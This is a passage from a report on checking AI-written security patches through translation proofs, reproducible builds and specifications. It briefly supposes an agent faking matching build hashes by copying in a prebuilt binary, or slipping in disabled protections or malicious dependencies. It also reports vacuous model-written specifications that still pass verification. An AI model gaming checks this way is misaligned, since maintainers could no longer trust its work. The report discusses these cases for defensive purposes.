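| R2C2 | 486 | 26 | 7 |
| VERT | 158 | 132 | 229 |
| RustAssure | 147 | 74 | 298 |

Three of the 26 differences R2C2 reported were real errors in the translation. In one, the C program stores the length of a string in a 32-bit integer. For a string of 2³² + 3 letters the stored length is 3, so the C program reads three letters and finishes normally. The Rust program makes an equally small array but goes through the whole string, and halts when it passes the end of the array. Hardly any test suite would include a string of four billion letters, and neither of the other tools produced a valid input that exposed the error. The other two errors are more debatable. When the computer runs out of memory, the C programs receive a null pointer and continue, while the Rust versions halt, which many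 maintainers would accept.

The remaining 23 were false alarms, caused by comparing compiled programs. When a C program adds 1 to the largest possible integer, the C standard doesn't define the result, so the Rust version may do anything. But the compiler had already turned the addition into one that wraps round to a negative number, which is defined behavior in LLVM IR. R2C2 then checked the Rust program against that result. A person has to review such cases. The proofs don't have this problem, because if the compilers are correct, a proof about the compiled programs also holds for the C source and the final Rust binary.

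R2C2 averaged 23.3 minutes and $2.91 per translation, excluding the seven failures. Half of the translations took 13 minutes or less. The slowest, a program with three nested loops, took over five and a half hours and cost $44.

These programs were very small, averaging 13 lines, and were mostly textbook algorithms. The translations also came from a newer model, so the low number of errors is weak evidence about the older translations that Hassnain tested.

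The trusted base is longer than the phrase "a small proof checker" suggests. It includes:

- Rocq's core and the definitions of behaviour and refinement;
- the program that reads LLVM IR into Rocq;
- the mathematical description of LLVM IR, including how memory works;
- descriptions of 25 C library functions, 49 Rust library functions and 29 built-in LLVM operations.

The list also includes the compilers when someone wants a conclusion about the C source or the final binary. A careful reviewer would also read the input limits, which Kim and colleagues set by hand, and check how the first agent matched arguments, since both help determine what the theorem states. A mistake in the description of one library function could affect every proof that relies on that description.

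Kim and colleagues also tried R2C2 on the reference code for QOI, a simple image format. This code is 312 lines long, much larger than the benchmark programs, and it reads and writes files. R2C2 treats opening, reading and closing a file as visible events, so the Rust program must produce the same events in the same order as the C program. The agent took 12.6 hours to prove the function that reads an image file and 7.0 hours to prove the one that writes it. This shows that the method can extend to real code with several functions and some input and output. R2C2 does not yet model how C buffers file data, and it would reject a correct translation that read in one call what the C program read in several.

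### Heimdall

Linux can load small programs into its kernel, for jobs such as filtering packets or recording which files a process opens. These eBPF programs are modern counterparts of the packet filters that Necula and Lee studied, but the supplier does not have to provide a proof. Instead, a part of the kernel called the verifier analyses each program and rejects any that might access forbidden memory or never finish.

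*HEIMDALL* (Dasu, Santra and colleagues, 2026) identifies programs that pass this verifier and still leak data. One, `bashreadline`, reports each command a user types. It fills in part of an 84-byte record but sends all of it, including bytes left over from earlier work. Those bytes contained addresses of kernel code, which Linux randomises to make attacks harder. Another program, `filetop`, copied about 4,000 bytes for every file name, however short.

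Heimdall uses a language model to translate such programs from C to Rust. It compiles each translation, runs it through the kernel's verifier and rejects code that bypasses Rust's safe interfaces. It then derives a formula for each compiled program's results by following every path through the program with the inputs left unknown. The Z3 solver searches for an input on which the two formulas differ. If there is none, the programs are equivalent. If there is one, a language model judges whether the translation is wrong or the C program has a bug. Heimdall retries a wrong translation, and a developer looks at a bug in the C program.

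The equivalence holds if every call to a kernel helper function succeeds and uninitialized memory reads as zero. These conditions let Heimdall accept a repair. The Rust version of `bashreadline` first fills the whole record with zeros, so it differs from the C version only when the leftover bytes are nonzero and the C version would leak them. This equivalence is the second of the three theorems, with the harmful cases excluded by assumption.

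A bug in `biostacks` shows a limit of the method. The program measures the size of a pointer instead of the array it points to, so it copies only eight bytes of a 16-byte command name and cuts the name short on ordinary runs. A correct Rust version is not equivalent to that program under any sensible condition, so Dasu and colleagues had to repair the C program before they could prove that the Rust version matched it.

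Heimdall proved the Rust translations of 109 out of 115 C programs equivalent to the originals, at an average of 17.7 minutes and $3.04 each. It only partly proved three others, and the remaining three were too large for the analysis. The work uncovered nine bugs in the C programs, and their developers have fixed eight. Four coding agents also translated 51 of the programs without Heimdall. Their Rust always compiled, but only 6 to 11 of each agent's translations were equivalent to the C. With Heimdall, the same agents each produced 36 to 50 equivalent translations.

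Heimdall's users have to trust Z3, the analysis framework angr, and the eBPF support that Dasu and colleagues wrote for it, including models of 56 kernel helper functions, because Heimdall does not produce a proof that a small checker can verify. To test these components, Dasu and colleagues ran ten of the translated Rust programs alongside the originals 100 times each, and the results matched every time. Nine of the ten Rust programs were slower than the originals on average, by 9% to 89%.

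### Proofs for individual fixes

R2C2 and Heimdall compare a rewrite with the original program. For a patch that stays in C, the natural theorem to prove is that the flaw is gone.

Two earlier systems used such a property to write the patch itself. Senx, from 2019, started with safety properties that people had written for particular kinds of flaw, such as "every access stays inside its buffer", and derived a check to enforce them. ExtractFix, from 2021, started with a crash. It took the condition the program had violated, traced it back through the code to a point where a fix was possible, and searched for a change that made the condition true. In `store_name`, the violated condition is i < 16 at the write. At the top of the function, this becomes `strlen(name) < 16`, which gives the one-line check with the right limit. Such a patch handles more than the reported input, but neither system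 produced a proof for an independent checker.

In recent work by Anthropic and Theorem, a verification company, Claude turned the existing fuzz tests of 123 open-source libraries into formal specifications, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* ("Hidden errors in software"). It proved that 239 entry points (functions that outside code can call) would not fail under stated conditions, and Rocq checked the proofs. Where Claude found a flaw, it fixed the code and wrote a new proof for the fixed version, producing the kind of patch this section discusses. One flaw, in an image decoder, needed about 64 MB of input and over 2 GB of memory to appear, so a fuzzer would be unlikely to reach it.

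Starting from fuzz tests was a clever choice because a fuzz test already contains a rough specification, which is that a sequence of calls must not crash whatever bytes it receives. The proofs are also about compiled machine code, so nobody has to trust the compiler. But that code was for RISC-V processors, and most people run these libraries on other processors, for which a compiler produces different code. The figures are Anthropic's own. They count successes, so they don't measure patch coverage.

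*Function Contracts and Beyond* (2026) describes Accord, which gives each C function a contract stating what it requires of its callers and what it guarantees. Accord also records the order in which outside code may call a library's functions. It proved memory safety for 259 functions, including some from industrial cryptographic software, and Rocq checked the proofs. It also proved that the code computes the right results, but only for red-black trees (a way of storing sorted data) and ML-DSA (a digital signature scheme). The guarantees hold only if callers keep to the contracts, so a proved library can still fail in a program that breaks them.

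### What proofs cost

A proof needs a mathematical description of everything the code uses, and often none exists. Runtime Verification's *Verifying Linux's Rust Code* recounts an attempt to verify part of Binder, which passes messages between processes in Linux. The tool that translates Rust into Lean could not handle a union, a piece of memory that holds different types of data at different times, and it produced no output for the code that parses messages. The engineers replaced the union with a plain array of 40 bytes and added checks that the layout still matched the real one. This worked, but it took specialists. A maintainer with an urgent flaw in similar code could not have met a requirement for a proof. Most of R2C2's seven failures had similar causes, such as data structures that refer to themselves.

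A proof can also miss errors caused by concurrency. The proof for `store_name` assumed that nothing changes the name while the function runs. If another thread can lengthen the name after `strlen` measures it, the function can overflow despite the check, and the patch also needs a lock. The proofs by Anthropic and Theorem cover only single-threaded programs. Heimdall only counts the operations that protect shared data and checks that both versions have the same number. Some kernel flaws are timing errors, such as the null-pointer crash described earlier, for which the right fix was a lock.

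Proofs have also been far longer than the code they cover. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), a summary of Kleppmann's essay, reports that the developers of seL4, a small operating-system kernel, spent 20 person-years and wrote 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C, or 23 lines of proof per line of code. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) puts the ratio at about eight to one for CompCert, a verified C compiler.

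Someone then has to keep the proof up to date. A proof applies to one exact version of a program, and a later patch can break any step that relied on the changed lines. Gerwin Klein and colleagues, who verified seL4, reported in 2009 that one new feature changed less than 5% of the code but took about a person-year to re-verify, because it broke assumptions used throughout the proof. A bounds check like the one in `store_name` would normally break much less of the proof. Still, a project that required proofs would have to do this work for every future change to the proved code, including changes unrelated to security.

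AI may help most with this kind of repair. A presentation from Lean (2026) describes how the researcher Ilya Sergey verified the rules that the Move programming language uses to control references to data, in a proof of 39,000 lines. Claude repaired broken proofs and handled routine cases, while Sergey had to supply the new strategies. The project took 27 working days, compared with an estimated five to six months without AI.

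Program size remains a limit even when the proofs are automatic. R2C2's time and cost rose steadily with the length of the compiled programs. On seven hard programs, GPT-6 Astra averaged 150 minutes and $156 per program, while GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 193 minutes and $27. In *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, astrangeattractor regards widely used programs of under 200,000 lines as the lower-risk targets for verification and recommends exploring other protections that can scale to larger programs. A project as large as Wireshark could still require proofs for a few components, such as its parsers.

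### Will proofs become cheap?

Kleppmann expects AI to change the economics of verification completely, and would then prefer AI-written code that has been proved correct to handwritten code. The company Galois goes further in *You Can’t Patch Your Way Out of This*, arguing that developers may be able to prove that flaws are absent instead of racing to patch them.

AI is getting better at writing machine-checked proofs, which strengthens the case for requiring them. Help Net Security's *Researchers develop technique to prevent software bugs* (2024) reported that Baldur, a system that generated proofs with a language model, succeeded nearly 66% of the time when combined with another tool. An early user of Claude Code wrote in Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* that it could complete many complex steps but still needed an expert to manage the project. Category Labs' *Finding bugs that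 frontier models miss* describes a proof about a payment system that took four person-weeks by hand in July 2025, and estimates that agents could now do over 95% of the work. Claude also wrote a machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. The proof is 13 million lines long, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic 'formalizes' Fermat's Last Theorem like never before using Claude*.

Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis made the classic case against program proofs in 1979. They wrote that mathematicians trust a theorem because other mathematicians read the proof, discuss it and use it in their own work. They argued that nobody will do this for a proof about a program because it is too long and dull. They added that real programs have complicated specifications and keep changing, so a proof would soon be out of date.

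Proof checkers have largely answered the first objection. Nobody needs to read 13 million lines if a small program can check them, and AI agents can do the tedious work. Proof repair by AI weakens the objection about change, though Sergey's project needed an expert throughout. The objection about specifications is the strongest today. Metz, reporting in *Cyber Defence* on companies that hope to verify the world's software, similarly notes that mathematics has had settled rules for centuries, whereas someone must first define how an application should behave. Even Clark Barrett, a Stanford professor who co-founded one of those companies and is optimistic about it, has to start with that definition.

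A verified program can still have bugs that its proofs don't cover. kirancodes.me describes how Claude tested a compression library written and verified in Lean. Claude ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, over 105 million executions in all, and found four inputs that crashed the program and one memory error. The memory error was a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program depends on. The other bug let an attacker make the library unusable, and nobody had written a specification to rule it out. jmason.ie (2026) notes that both bugs lay outside what the proofs covered. The fuzzers found no memory errors in the C code generated from the verified library.

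Neither bug came from an invalid proof, which is good evidence for Kleppmann's claim that such proofs will rarely get past the checker. The bugs are also a reason for maintainers to keep fuzzing proved code, especially as the whole search took less than a day of machine time.

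## Requiring that the patched program can be rebuilt identically

Reviews, tests and proofs mostly concern source code, but most people install a binary that somebody else compiled. An attacker who controls the build computer can add code to the binary without changing the stored source. In the SolarWinds attack, which came to light in December 2020, malware on the company's build system replaced one source file during compilation, so a review of the stored source would not have found the malicious code.

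Reproducible builds let independent parties detect this kind of tampering by compiling the source and comparing their binaries with the distributed one. A match does not make the patch correct, though. Levsen (2026) notes in *reproduce.debian.net* that insecure software is still insecure when it builds reproducibly.

A program compiled with a sanitizer is a different binary from the one users install, so a project should also run its tests on the release binary.

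### How two builders get the same file

The builders all start with the same compiler version, libraries and compiler options. Debian records these in a `.buildinfo` file whenever it builds a package, and rebuilders install the versions listed there.

They then remove whatever varies from one computer to another. Programs often contain the build date or the path of the build directory. Some build tools also process files in whatever order the disk lists them, so the builders sort the list first.

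Finally, each party builds the program and publishes a hash of the resulting file, which is a short value calculated from every byte. Two different files almost never have the same hash, so the parties can compare hashes instead of whole programs.

Suppose the developers of the buffer example want users to see when the program was built, and add this line:

```c
const char build_date[] = __DATE__;
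```

The compiler replaces `__DATE__` with the current date. A maintainer who builds the program on 14 September 2026 gets "Sep 14 2026", and a volunteer who builds it two days later gets "Sep 16 2026". The two files differ by one byte, so their hashes don't match.

A malicious change can be just as small. The limit of 15 in the bounds check is typically one byte in the compiled program, and changing it to 16 restores the overflow. Comparing hashes can't distinguish this change from a harmless change of date, so the builders have to remove the harmless differences first.

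For dates, they set a variable called `SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH` to a time in seconds since the start of 1970, usually the time of the last change to the source. Recent versions of the main C compilers use this number instead of the clock. In the table, 1789387200 is noon UTC on 14 September 2026, and A, B and C stand for three different hashes.

| Build | `SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH` | Date in the binary | Hash |
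| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maintainer, 14 September | not set | Sep 14 2026 | A |
| Volunteer, 16 September | not set | Sep 16 2026 | B |
| Maintainer, 14 September | 1789387200 | Sep 14 2026 | A |
| Volunteer, 16 September | 1789387200 | Sep 14 2026 | A |
| Tampered build with a limit of 16 | 1789387200 | Sep 14 2026 | C |

Once the dates agree, only the tampered build differs. *AROMA+* (2026) describes a real case from Maven, a repository of Java packages, in which only the date kept a package from building identically. When the researchers set their computer's clock to the time of the original release, they got the same checksum.

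### What agreement shows

Suppose five rebuilders publish the same hash as the distributor. If an attacker had tampered only with the distributor's build computer, the hashes would not have matched. To make them match, the attacker would have to corrupt all six builds in the same way, or corrupt something that all six share. One honest rebuilder with clean tools is therefore enough to reveal the tampering.

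*Reproducible Builds for Quantum Computing* (2025) argues that users gain nothing from reproducible builds until independent verifiers exist and installers use their results, and that very few such verifiers existed. In its June report, Reproducible Builds (2026) describes repro-threshold, a demonstration for Debian that requests signed confirmation from two rebuilders before it installs a package.

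Independent rebuilders are hard to count because one operator may run several web addresses. The programmer kpcyrd wrote a tool that reports how much of a Debian system other people have reproduced, but hesitated to add a count of confirming parties because, as *debian-repro-status 0.4.0 released* explains, three addresses may belong to only two operators.

Separate operators can also share a compiler. Debian's rebuilders deliberately install the compiler version that Debian used, so they would all share any backdoor in it. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described such a backdoor in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*:

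1. The attacker changes the compiler's source so that the compiler adds a secret password whenever it compiles the login program.
2. The attacker adds a second change, which makes the compiler insert both changes whenever it compiles its own source.
3. The attacker compiles this compiler, keeps the binary and restores the original source.

The source is now clean, but the binary adds the attack to every new version of the compiler. Everyone who builds the login program with that compiler gets a program with the same secret password and the same hash.

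*Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2009) describes a way to detect this using a second compiler. Let S be the suspect compiler's source and A its binary, and suppose A produces an exact copy of itself when it compiles S. Let T be an unrelated compiler for the same language.

1. Compile S with T. The result, B₁, has different bytes from A, because T generates different machine code, but it should do the same job.
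2. Compile S with B₁ to get B₂.
3. Compare B₂ with A.

If A has not been tampered with, A and B₁ both do what S describes, so they should give identical output when they compile S, and B₂ should match A bit for bit. If A contains Thompson's attack and T does not, B₂ lacks the attack and differs from A. T can have ordinary bugs as long as they don't affect the compilation of S. Wheeler formally proved the method's guarantee and tried it on four compilers, including GCC, the main compiler for Linux.

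The comparison requires a compiler that builds reproducibly, and not every compiler does. A distribution can make the comparison once for each compiler version, so the work doesn't grow with the number of patches.

### Signed provenance

Build provenance is a statement of who built a file, from which source and by what process. The best-known standard is SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts). Version 1.0, from 2023, has three levels for builds. Level 1 requires a provenance statement, and level 2 requires a hosted build service to sign it. At level 3, the service must also isolate builds from each other and keep the signing key away from the build scripts.

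Checking a signature takes a fraction of a second and requires no rebuild. But the user has to trust the build service, since an attacker who controls it can make it sign a tampered file. A rebuild elsewhere would expose the tampering. For this reason, Tim Bastin and Jacek Galowicz consider matching hashes stronger protection against build tampering than provenance alone. They build the container images for a project called DevGuard on two separate platforms and compare the hashes.

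*S3C2 Summit 2025-03* (2025) reports that some industry participants at a meeting on software supply chains saw no value in builds that produce the same output twice and preferred provenance. That preference is easier to defend for closed-source software, which outsiders can't rebuild.

Provenance can also help rebuilders find the right version of the source. *Reproducibility is Not Enough* (Solarin, Kalu and colleagues, 2026) studied 34,005 packages from npm, PyPI, Crates.io and RubyGems, where maintainers build packages themselves and upload the results. Between 53% and 87% of completed rebuilds matched the published package, depending on the repository, even though the researchers accepted some differences in files that don't run. The main obstacle was working out which version of the source a package came from. Only 2.0% to 6.6% of packages had provenance, and it did not include everything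 needed for a rebuild.

### The XZ Utils backdoor

XZ Utils is a set of compression tools that Linux distributions rely on. In *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor*, Malka (2025) recounts how someone using the name Jia Tan spent three years gaining the trust of the project's maintainer, then released two versions with a backdoor. The backdoor let an attacker with a particular key run commands on machines that used the remote-login program SSH. Andres Freund, a developer at Microsoft, found it in March 2024 while investigating a half-second slowdown in SSH.

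The malicious machine code was in the project's public repository, disguised as compressed test files. The instructions for extracting it and adding it to the program were only in the release archives, the packaged copies of the source that Jia Tan prepared and signed. The build script `build-to-host.m4` had extra lines in these archives. Many distributions compiled XZ from the archives, but people who read the code mostly looked at the repository.

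An ordinary rebuild would not have exposed the attack, because Debian treated the archive as the source. Every rebuilder would have started from the malicious script and produced the same backdoored library. Jia Tan's signature was also genuine, and a provenance statement naming Jia Tan's own computer as the builder would have been true. A stricter rule requiring a hosted service to generate the archive from the repository would have made the attack harder, because the extra lines would have had to come from a recorded change or build step.

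Regenerating the XZ archive from the repository and comparing the two archives would have revealed the extra lines used in the attack. The PostgreSQL database project makes its archives reproducible, so anyone can run this check on them. Comparing an archive directly with the repository is less useful, because archives usually contain many generated files that the repository lacks. Josefsson (2025), in *Verified Reproducible Tarballs*, calls auditing them "hard and boring work for humans".

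Malka proposes compiling the program once from the archive and once from the repository, then comparing the binaries. He tried this on NixOS, a Linux distribution. The libraries were identical for a clean version of XZ, and also for the backdoored version, because the malicious script targeted Debian and Fedora and did nothing on NixOS. When Malka set a variable that the script checked for, the libraries differed. The one from the archive was 258 KB instead of 210 KB and contained an extra function that analysts had already linked to the backdoor. The comparison would have detected the backdoor on a system that the attacker targeted, but not on NixOS.

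Days after the discovery, Vincent Bernat argued on Debian's mailing list that if Debian had built from the repository, the attacker would have put the missing part there. This is plausible, since the fake test files were already in the repository and nobody had noticed them. But the extra lines were readable code, and more people could have seen them in the repository, so the comparison would have made the attack riskier for the attacker without ruling it out.

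The comparison also requires knowing which version in the repository matches the archive. The July 2026 Reproducible Builds report summarises a test of this on 2,984 Python packages. Matching version labels appeared to work for 85% of them. For the rest, auditors would have had to search 10.3 million recorded changes. A tool called VCAligner, which compares file contents instead of labels, reduced that number to under 65,000.

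### How much software already qualifies

The shares vary widely. The Debian figures below come from Levsen and cover the most common type of processor. The others come from studies that Reproducible Builds summarises, including *Understanding Build Reproducibility in the F-Droid Ecosystem* (Nanni, Malka and colleagues, 2026), which covers a collection of Android apps, and *No Snake Oil* (Dietrich, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which covers Python packages.

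| Software | Share identical when rebuilt |
| --- | --- |
| Debian, next release, May 2026 | 97.2% |
| Debian, current stable release, May 2026 | 95.6% |
| Debian, security updates to the stable release, May 2026 | 82.7% |
| Nix packages, 2024 | up to 93% |
| F-Droid app versions that had matched before and still build | 94% |
| Python packages from PyPI | 15.4% or 19.1%, depending on the rebuilding tool |

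These rates measure slightly different things. Debian's rebuilders copy the original build environment as closely as they can. Reproducible Builds runs a separate test that deliberately varies the environment, and 95.2% of the packages in Debian's next release still matched. Gevers, of Debian's release team, considers the first kind of test the one that matters to users, because it covers the binaries they install.

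The F-Droid result comes from 18,904 app versions that matched when they were published. Only 83% still built, so about 78% could still pass the full check. Missing dependencies caused 76% of the failed builds. A project that wants to verify old releases therefore has to keep copies of everything the build uses.

Dates remain a common cause of mismatches, and Levsen ranks them first, ahead of build paths. But *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?* (2025) attributes only about 15% of the failures in Nix to embedded dates. In *It's Not Just Timestamps* (2026), a study of Docker images (packaged programs with their supporting files), 78% of 954 comparisons differed in file order and 43% showed leftover system logs. In the four package repositories Solarin and colleagues studied, the remaining causes included tools and dependencies without fixed versions.

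### Repairing builds automatically

Volunteers have done most of the repairs so far. Levsen counts 4,347 fixed reproducibility bugs in Debian since the work began over a decade ago. Researchers have built tools to find the file or command that causes a mismatch, and some of these tools also propose a patch based on earlier repairs.

*Unlocking Reproducibility* (2025) presents BuildGen, which writes the instructions for rebuilding a Maven package from its source. *Causes and Canonicalization of Unreproducible Builds in Java* (2025) describes a method that leaves the build unchanged and converts the original and rebuilt binaries to a standard form before comparing them. Dietrich, Sun and colleagues do something similar for Python with daleq4py. Among rebuilds from equivalent source, it established that 60.2% of those produced by one rebuilding tool and 78.9% of those produced by another matched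 the published packages.

If the files are converted before they are compared, the conversion rules must also be trusted. A rule that ignores a date is probably safe, but a rule that ignores a file could hide an attack if the program ever runs that file. Repairing the build and then comparing every byte is better where possible.

Language models could do some of these repairs. *A Benchmark for Language Models in Real-World System Building* (2026) tested six models on packages that failed to build on another type of processor. The models could fix simple problems with dependencies and configuration but struggled with more complex ones. Making a build succeed is a different task from making it reproducible, and newer models may do better at both. An agent can test reproducibility without help by building twice and comparing the hashes. But it could also get matching hashes by making the build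 script copy in a finished binary instead of compiling the source, so someone has to check how it achieved the match.

### The cost in coverage and time

Whether a patch meets this requirement depends mostly on the program it changes. A small source patch will rarely stop a program from building reproducibly, but if the program already doesn't, even a perfect patch will fail until someone repairs the build. A strict rule would therefore block about 4% of patches if they were spread evenly over Debian's stable release, and about 17% if they resembled its recent security updates. The second estimate is less certain because it is based on only 15 failures among roughly 87 packages. On PyPI, requiring identical bytes would block more than 80% of patches.

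Users who install only reproduced packages may lose more, because repro-threshold also requires every dependency to pass. If 97.2% of packages passed and the failures were spread at random, a program with 20 dependencies would have about a 55% chance of installing. The real chance is probably better, since the most widely used packages tend to pass. An example system on Levsen's slides had 2,268 packages, 60 of which could not be reproduced.

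Debian introduced a milder rule in May 2026. New packages must be reproducible before they can enter "testing", the collection that becomes the next release, and packages already there must not become less reproducible (Gevers, 2026, *bits from the release team*). Maintainers can ask for exceptions, and older packages that never built reproducibly can stay for now. The rule does not apply to security updates for the stable release, so it can't delay a patch there.

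If a program already builds reproducibly, the check adds roughly the time of one more build. For Wireshark, the slow build mentioned earlier, that could be about two hours on an eight-core machine. Several parties can rebuild at once, so adding more need not add much delay, although users have to wait for the slowest one whose confirmation they require. Repairing an unreproducible build can take far longer, so it is best done before an urgent flaw appears. A project that can't wait could release the patch first and withdraw it if a later rebuild doesn't match.

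### When an agent can change the build

The project's build scripts and list of dependencies are part of the source, so a reproducible build uses them as written. If an agent's patch turns off a compiler protection or adds a malicious library, every rebuild will include that change and the hashes will match, because the check only detects differences between builds.

New dependencies can also run code before anyone uses the patched program. Packages from npm, the main JavaScript repository, can include a script that runs automatically during installation. In June 2026, kpcyrd reported several waves of malware in a package collection for Arch Linux. Every incident he examined used an npm package with such a script. An agent that added one of these packages could compromise the build computers of the maintainers and every rebuilder. Recording the hash of each dependency ensures that everyone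 downloads the same file, but that file can still be malicious.

When a fix needs an exception to a rule against editing build files, the person who approves the exception should also read the installation scripts of any new dependency. The builders can disconnect the build from the internet so that it can use only files someone has already approved. They should reject compiled files and be suspicious of unexplained test data, since the XZ attacker hid machine code in test files.

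Reproducible builds help maintainers check changes that should not affect the program. If an agent says it has only tidied a build script, the maintainers can build the program before and after the change, with the same source and `SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH`. If the two builds have identical hashes, the change made no difference to the program in that environment. The XZ script behaved differently on different distributions, so the maintainers should repeat the comparison on each system they release for.

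## Who writes the tests and specifications

Tests and proofs require somebody to first write down what a program should do, whereas two people who rebuild a program only need to compare their files. If an AI agent writes both a patch and its test or specification, maintainers who don't trust the agent's code may still be trusting its account of what the code should do. Researchers disagree about how much requiring patches to take a checkable form helps in that case.

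### Short specifications and hard decisions

Advocates of verification point out that a specification can be much shorter than the code. The full specification of `store_name`, given earlier, takes two sentences, one for names of at most 15 bytes and one for longer names. An agent might meet this specification with one line of code or sixty, but the maintainers would still need to read only those two sentences, which they could reuse for every later patch to the function.

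For some properties, nobody has to write a specification. The requirement that every memory access stay inside its array, for example, means the same thing in every C program. *Do Unit Proofs Work?* (2025) describes how tools such as CBMC, a bounded model checker for C, automatically insert a check for this at each memory access. Because the tool adds the check, the agent can't weaken it by changing the wording.

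Other researchers think the hard part is stating the intended behaviour. Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Verus-SpecGym* that as agents get better at writing code and proofs, the bottleneck becomes turning an informal request into the right formal statement. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) likewise identifies the effort of writing specifications as the main limit on the use of formal verification.

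The two sentences about `store_name` are short only because somebody has already decided whether the function should reject a long name or cut it to fit, whether the limit counts letters or bytes ("José" has four letters but five bytes in the common UTF-8 encoding), and whether an empty name is allowed. These decisions may exist only in a maintainer's memory or in the way other code happens to use the function.

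Each argument holds for different obligations. For memory errors, ordinary software can produce the no-harm and preservation statements without relying on the agent, so requiring a checkable form reduces how much maintainers have to trust the model. A person or a model still has to write the statement of what the code is meant to do, so maintainers who rely on a proof of that statement have to trust whoever wrote it.

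### True statements that don't help

A specification usually has a precondition P, which describes the inputs a function must handle, and a postcondition Q, which describes the acceptable results. A proof shows that for every input satisfying P, the result satisfies Q.

A proof is vacuous if every program would satisfy the statement being proved. *VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) checks for two ways this can happen. Either no input satisfies the precondition P, so there is nothing to prove, or every possible result satisfies the postcondition Q. The proof checker correctly accepts such a proof, but the proof gives no information about the program.

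A statement that isn't empty can also be useless. For example, an agent might add a precondition that the name is at most 15 bytes long. The table compares that statement with three others.

| Statement | Original function | Patch with a limit of 8 | Patch with a limit of 15 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| If a name has over 15 bytes and under 10, no write passes the end of the buffer | true | true | true |
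| If a name has at most 15 bytes, no write passes the end of the buffer | true | true | true |
| For every name, no write passes the end of the buffer | false | true | true |
| The full specification | false | false | true |

The statement in the top row applies to no names, because no name is both longer than 15 bytes and shorter than 10. The statement about names of at most 15 bytes applies to many real names, but to none that trigger the flaw. Even the original function satisfies it, so proving it does not show that the patch fixed anything.

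Maintainers can catch this mistake by running the old program through the same check. A no-harm statement about a patch should be false for the unpatched program, just as the proof of vulnerability should crash it. A prover may fail to prove a true statement, so the best evidence that the statement is false for the old program is an input on which that program violates it.

The precondition would be reasonable if every caller checked the length before calling `store_name`. *AutoSOUP* (Amusuo, Le Lievre and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example in C. A caller passes an array of ten elements to a loop that runs one time too many, so a record count of ten makes the loop write an eleventh element. A tool that assumes the count is below ten finds no error, while one that assumes it is at most ten finds the overflow. AutoSOUP therefore starts with loose assumptions and adds stricter ones only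 to remove false alarms. It then checks each added assumption against the code that calls the function, and if a caller breaks the assumption, the flaw is real.

A check can also be empty because it never reaches the comparison it is meant to make. This happened when VERT's model checker passed the faulty n² function described earlier. Hassnain found that it passed 21 defective functions in all without reaching the assertion that the two results were equal. A simple way to detect this is to replace the assertion with one that is always false. If the check still passes, it never reached the assertion.

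### How good model-written specifications are

When asked to write a specification, models rarely seem to produce a completely empty one. Wang and colleagues collected 7,081 model-written specifications for small Rust functions, each with code that the verifier Verus had accepted, and flagged 104 (1.5%) as empty. In an analysis of 115 failed attempts in the verification language Dafny, *Re:Form* (2025) classes four specifications as trivial and 60 as too weak.

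A badly designed prompt can lead a model to write programs that pass verification without being checked for correct results. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to reproduce an earlier method for writing verified programs. The Dafny verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs on one set of tasks, but 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition. For those programs, Dafny had checked properties such as whether they would finish, but not whether they computed the right answer. The example in the prompt had no postcondition either, so the result doesn't measure how well the model can write specifications. It does show that the acceptance rate can be high even when few programs are checked for correct answers.

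Weak specifications are a more common problem. One task in the VerusEval study asked for the shortest list in a collection. The model's specification required the result to have the right length but didn't require it to be in the collection. Given the lists [1, 2] and [3], a program could return [9] and still pass.

Only 42.3% of the 7,081 specifications passed all three of the study's checks, which were a check for emptiness, a test on sample inputs and results, and a comparison with a reference. That figure is probably too low. In over half of the flagged cases, the only evidence was that Verus had failed to prove the specification equivalent to the reference. Wang and colleagues also reviewed 61 suspicious references and marked 36 as likely defects. The finding that 23.6% of the accepted specifications failed on at least one sample is firmer. Most of the models were also fairly old, including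 GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick.

Agarwal and colleagues tested newer models on 581 problems from programming contests. They ran each specification on the contest's official tests and on inputs that competitors had devised to break one another's solutions. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a specification that passed every test for 77.8% of the problems, while the other leading models did so for 51.1% to 57.8%. The models often failed to write a good specification for a problem they could solve in code.

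The mistakes are easy to overlook. Agarwal and colleagues describe a program that must find the first position of a number in a sorted list. One faulty specification accepts any position where the number occurs. Another requires the list to be strictly increasing, which rules out repeated numbers, the only case in which "first" matters. Contest problems come with careful descriptions and examples, which many vulnerability reports lack.

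Vempaty and colleagues also tested their own system, in which one agent writes the specification and another writes the code. The system rejects a proof that doesn't refer to the specification. Of the programs in which every part had a proof, 124 out of 1,080 (11.5%) failed hidden tests on one set of Rust tasks, and 229 out of 1,545 (14.8%) failed on another. Some failures may have come from faulty tests or the translation into Rust, but weak specifications are a plausible cause. Having a separate agent write the specification therefore doesn't guarantee that it is right.

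### Tests that repeat the patch's mistake

A model that reads faulty code before writing tests is more likely to repeat the fault in the tests. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) had five models write programs for three sets of Python tasks. They kept the programs that gave wrong answers, except those that failed more than half of the reference tests, since those faults were too easy to find. The models then wrote tests for these programs. The tests detected about 14% of the faults when the model wrote them after the faulty code, and 25% when it wrote them before any code. Asking the models to reason step by step did not remove the difference.

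The effect can last a long time in a real project. In *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026) planted errors in 145 past changes to three Python projects (SciPy, pandas and Qiskit). They kept only errors that the project's own tests missed, then asked a model to write tests for each faulty change. Depending on the project, 8% to 17% of the new tests passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct code. Only 2.4% to 4.8% did the reverse and revealed the error. Most of the others gave the same result on both versions.

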